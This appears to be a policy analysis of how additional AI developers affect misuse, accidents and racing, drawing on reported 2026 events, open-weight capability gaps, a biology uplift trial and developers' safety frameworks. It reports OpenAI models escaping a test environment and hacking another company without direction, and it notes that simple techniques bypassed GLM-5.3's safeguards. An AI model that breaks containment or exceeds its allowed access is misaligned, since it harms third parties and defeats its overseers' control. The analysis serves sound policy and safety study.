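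Cooperation has gone furthest where it also protects the companies' business. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026)). A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create an antitrust exemption for work on AI security. Its definition of unauthorised access includes backdoors and manipulated training data, so companies might be able to compare evidence of hidden loyalties planted by intruders. It is less clear that the definition would cover a loyalty planted by a company's own chief executive, who could claim to have authorised it.

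### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

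The government and the companies added deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

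Compliance is voluntary, and the accord names no penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the results private (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). A private audit could still help a board restrain a chief executive, but competitors, legislators and the public could not act on its findings.

Common standards could strengthen the developers' checks on one another. If every auditor asked the same questions and published the answers, a company that hid a model or skipped a test would be easier to notice. Developers that had agreed on limits could also refuse a dangerous request together, which five companies deciding separately would almost never do. But the accord's four commitments concern the companies' control of their models, and none limits what the government may ask a company to build.

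The arrangement also brings the companies closer to the executive branch. They negotiated the dates with a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice-chairs include Ferguson and Emil Michael, who wrote the assessment that the Defense Department used against Anthropic.

Ferguson's presence does not make the companies' cooperation legal. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that competitors are not immune from antitrust law just because officials knew of their agreement and tacitly approved of it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can therefore sue regardless of the White House's view, which is a safeguard against a cartel that federal officials favor. But those officials can choose whom to prosecute, so companies that rely on their tolerance have a reason not to offend them. Congress could remove much of that pressure by listing the safety agreements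 it permits and requiring companies to publish any they make, because a president could not withdraw that permission alone.

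## How much extra developers add to misuse and racing

Rival developers could restrain one another and still do more harm than good if each new one added enough misuse, accidents and racing. The harm the next developer adds depends on what people can already do without it and on how well it protects its models.

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs only one suitable model. Suppose each of five closed developers has a 5% chance in a given year of letting such a person get past the safeguards on its service or into the computers that hold its weights. The chance that at least one fails is 23%. A sixth developer that was just as careful would raise it to 26%, but a sixth with a 40% chance of failing would raise it to 54%. If a developer publishes its weights, anyone who wants to misuse the model can get it.

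These figures overstate the added harm when the new model is no better than one people can already download.

| Added developer | What it offers a misuser | When that adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and well secured | One more set of safeguards to get past | Open-weight models can already do the same work |
| Closed and weakly secured | Weights to steal | The stolen model is no better than a free one |
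| Publishes its weights | A model that nobody can withdraw | Somebody has already published a better one |

### How soon open weights catch up

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model immediately placed ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one broad ranking of text answers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* judged that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, disputed estimate of six to nine.

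By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, so the gap has widened and narrowed for more than two years without closing.

Misuse depends more on particular skills than on general ability, and Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. The British and American government bodies that test AI gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network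 had no active defenders, so that result is evidence of a danger to small, badly protected organisations rather than to well-defended ones.

Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The tests of Kimi K3 gave little reason to revise that estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, at the low end of that range.

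AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in more detail. It matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier in the simulated network attack. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A full run at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it trailed.

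| Open-weight model (2026) | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | General ability | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | General ability | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December) | General ability | 175 days |

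One more developer publishing its weights can add very little to misuse. Amazon released Ergo four weeks after the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most misusers probably gained nothing from Ergo. If Moonshot had never released Kimi K3, people who wanted a better open-weight hacking tool than GLM-5.2 would have had to wait about a month for GLM-5.3. When several developers publish similarly capable models within about a month of each other, stopping all of them would prevent much more misuse than stopping one, but a merger of American developers would not stop the Chinese ones.

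Open and closed models differ more in their safeguards than in the few months of progress between them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But CAISI, the American testing body, said of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

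### Copying through outputs

Distilling closed models may have helped open-weight developers catch up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later made the same accusation against Moonshot. In September, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

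Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An unnamed American official called it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the hacking results as support for the accusation that Moonshot copied Claude. If Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers, the safeguards that stop Claude from writing attacks would also have kept attacks out of the training data, which would explain why Kimi K3 did better at general work than at hacking. But Moonshot could have produced the same pattern without copying any model, by concentrating its training on ordinary programming.

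If copying matters as much as the American official believes, even a closed developer with perfect security can contribute to proliferation by selling access to the model most worth copying. A developer behind the leader would give copiers little they could not already get, unless it monitored its customers less closely than the leader does.

### Attacks and thefts so far

The best-documented AI-assisted attacks used closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it described a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords.

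Anthropic noticed both campaigns and banned the accounts. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider could have seen what they were doing. Attackers therefore probably use open-weight models more often than the public record shows, and we cannot determine from that record which kind of developer has contributed more to hacking.

Several developers have also lost secrets through leaks and theft. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an early version of one of the French company's models. A hacker read messages on OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023 but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing designs for the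 company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies.

No thief in these cases obtained the weights of the best closed model of the day. But three of the four breaches involved people with legitimate access, which suggests that a developer's security depends heavily on whom it trusts. A new developer that shared its weights with many partners would be vulnerable to a breach even if its own computers were secure.

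A stolen model also loses much of its value with time. If thieves took weights that were six months ahead of open-weight models at hacking, they would have about six months before anyone could download a similar model. They could do serious damage in that time, and a foreign intelligence service could use the model in secret.

### Recorded software flaws

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 software flaws found that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

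Even that steady share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 the year before, and attackers may exploit some of the newest flaws later. But the flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is usually the first step towards fixing it. The figures are good evidence that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but they do not separate the effect of better models from that of having more developers.

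### A trial with novices in a laboratory

AI help with biological weapons would be more dangerous than help with hacking. The best evidence on it comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

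The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
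| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference between the groups in the main result could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were consistent with AI making success anywhere from modestly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

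So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing its tasks would not have shown that a participant could make a weapon.

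A more serious limitation is that the models in the trial dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more than a year newer than most of those models and matches the general ability of a closed model from September 2026. The models that novices used were also text assistants, and Hong and colleagues warn that AI with specialised biology tools might help more.

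The trial compared access to AI with no access, but an extra developer only adds to what several others already sell. If access to three companies' models made little difference in 2025, adding a fourth company with similar models would have made even less difference. That conclusion may not hold for newer models. It also depends on the extra developer's safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

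### Accidents during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers, caused harm without anyone misusing its models. It was testing the abilities of two models when they left the test environment and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Nobody had told the models to attack the company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*, reported that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

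Some observers called the OpenAI incident a "warning shot", a phrase ABC News used in the headline of *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). OpenAI said in response that developers must build stronger safeguards and defensive tools alongside advanced hacking abilities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Advanced OpenAI models break into internet, hack other company without direction*.

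These accidents involved neither published weights nor theft, so a closed developer with good security can still add to this danger. By August, three of the five American developers near the front (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had reported such break-ins. A sixth developer with the same accident rate would raise the expected number of accidents by about a fifth.

That estimate assumes the sixth developer would learn nothing from the others. Similar accidents at several companies in a short time suggest a shared weakness in how developers contain their tests. Once one company explains what went wrong, the rest can fix that weakness.

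### Safety frameworks and their clauses about rivals

Some evidence on racing comes from developers' safety frameworks, in which they say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

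Over the next two years, the largest American developers adopted frameworks that took account of what their rivals did.

| Framework | What it allows or assumes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (October 2024) | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but would then acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
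| Google DeepMind (2025) | Google's use of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta (2025) | A model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible |

The Meta rule has a similar effect to the others without mentioning a race. If a competitor's model already makes some catastrophe possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it.

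Reasoning of this kind can be correct for each company but dangerous when all of them use it. Six developers might each find that their own model adds little to the risk from the other five, so none would take responsibility for the total. The reasoning also makes the least careful developer unusually important, because if it released a dangerous model without safeguards, these clauses could allow every rival to relax its own. A new developer with strong safeguards would not trigger them.

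In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks acceptable whatever others did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic changed the policy because of competition it expected, and did not claim that rivals had already forced it to weaken a safeguard.

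Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its researchers often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had become more interested in growth than in safety rules. One company alone might also be unable to take some of the strictest measures, such as protecting weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services. Of all the reasons, only the fear of being overtaken would get worse with each added rival, though more rivals would also make it harder to agree on joint measures.

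*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises. Participants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone, since earlier writing about such policies mentioned "escape clauses". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was blunter than the policy, saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

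Some promises in the new policy still depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in AI that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay development until it can.

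These promises would seldom apply in a crowded field. When rivals are close enough to check the leader, there is no clear lead. And if each of Anthropic's competitors independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be 41% with four competitors and only 17% with eight. Regulation that set minimum safeguards for every developer would remove this disadvantage of having many developers.

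One of the industry-wide recommendations, aimed directly at capture, is that once AI can automate research, no insider should be able to use it to cause a catastrophe, and controls should cover everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO". Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its rivals do, but it plans to keep central records of its AI development and search them for suspicious conduct by insiders.

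### Shorter tests

Journalists have also reported that developers are spending less time on testing. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for dangerous abilities into about a week. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time.

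| Change | The company's explanation | What critics or insiders inferred |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's week of tests on GPT-4o | The launch was stressful, but OpenAI cut no corners | Leaders put the launch date ahead of safety |
| OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 | Automated tests had made the work more efficient | Competition had led OpenAI to rush |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | A lone pause could leave less careful rivals in front, and some measures need collective action | Anthropic would let safety interfere little with its business |

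OpenAI's explanation could be partly right, because software can run in a day many tests that people once ran by hand. But automation does not help an outside expert who needs time to get to know a new model. Shorter tests can also have causes other than racing. In 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent tests had left too little time for thorough ones.

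### When competition raised standards

Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top". The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

Competition probably explains only part of why developers published safety policies. Anthropic's policy gave other developers an example to copy, but they also faced government deadlines. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before the next summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to have one.

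Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to implement, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Having more developers is useful here because each can discover a cheap improvement that the rest then copy. Such copying will do less for expensive safeguards, which racing threatens most.

When GLM-5.3 was released, people could download a strong hacking model for free, which gave closed developers an excuse to loosen their safeguards. Claude's safeguards still held in the tests that Fasano and colleagues published the following month. One company's behaviour over a few weeks is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that every developer quickly lowers its standards to match the least careful one.

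### Whether defence keeps up

Supporters of having many developers reply that defenders get the new models too. This is most convincing for closed developers that give defenders early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Organisations that Glasswing left out can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders.

Open-weight models help defenders who cannot get into either programme. Banks and hospitals can run them without sending private data to a provider. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but accept that its skills can benefit people who protect computer systems. But AISI treats the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders, and by its measurements that time has shortened.

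Finding flaws is only useful if somebody fixes them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller organisations and volunteers have struggled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers.

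Even a quick security fix can help attackers before it protects users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It succeeded against six recent versions, using about $1,000 of computing power. Sending updates sooner after publishing a fix would give attackers less time, whichever developer had supplied their model.

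None of this evidence applies to biology. Mozilla can send a repaired browser to 200 million people within days, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took almost 11 months to get from a published genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. Better AI might shorten the design of a vaccine, but companies would still have to test it on people and manufacture it. A new open-weight model that gave real help with biological weapons would therefore be far more dangerous than one equally good at hacking, even if defenders could download it on the same day.
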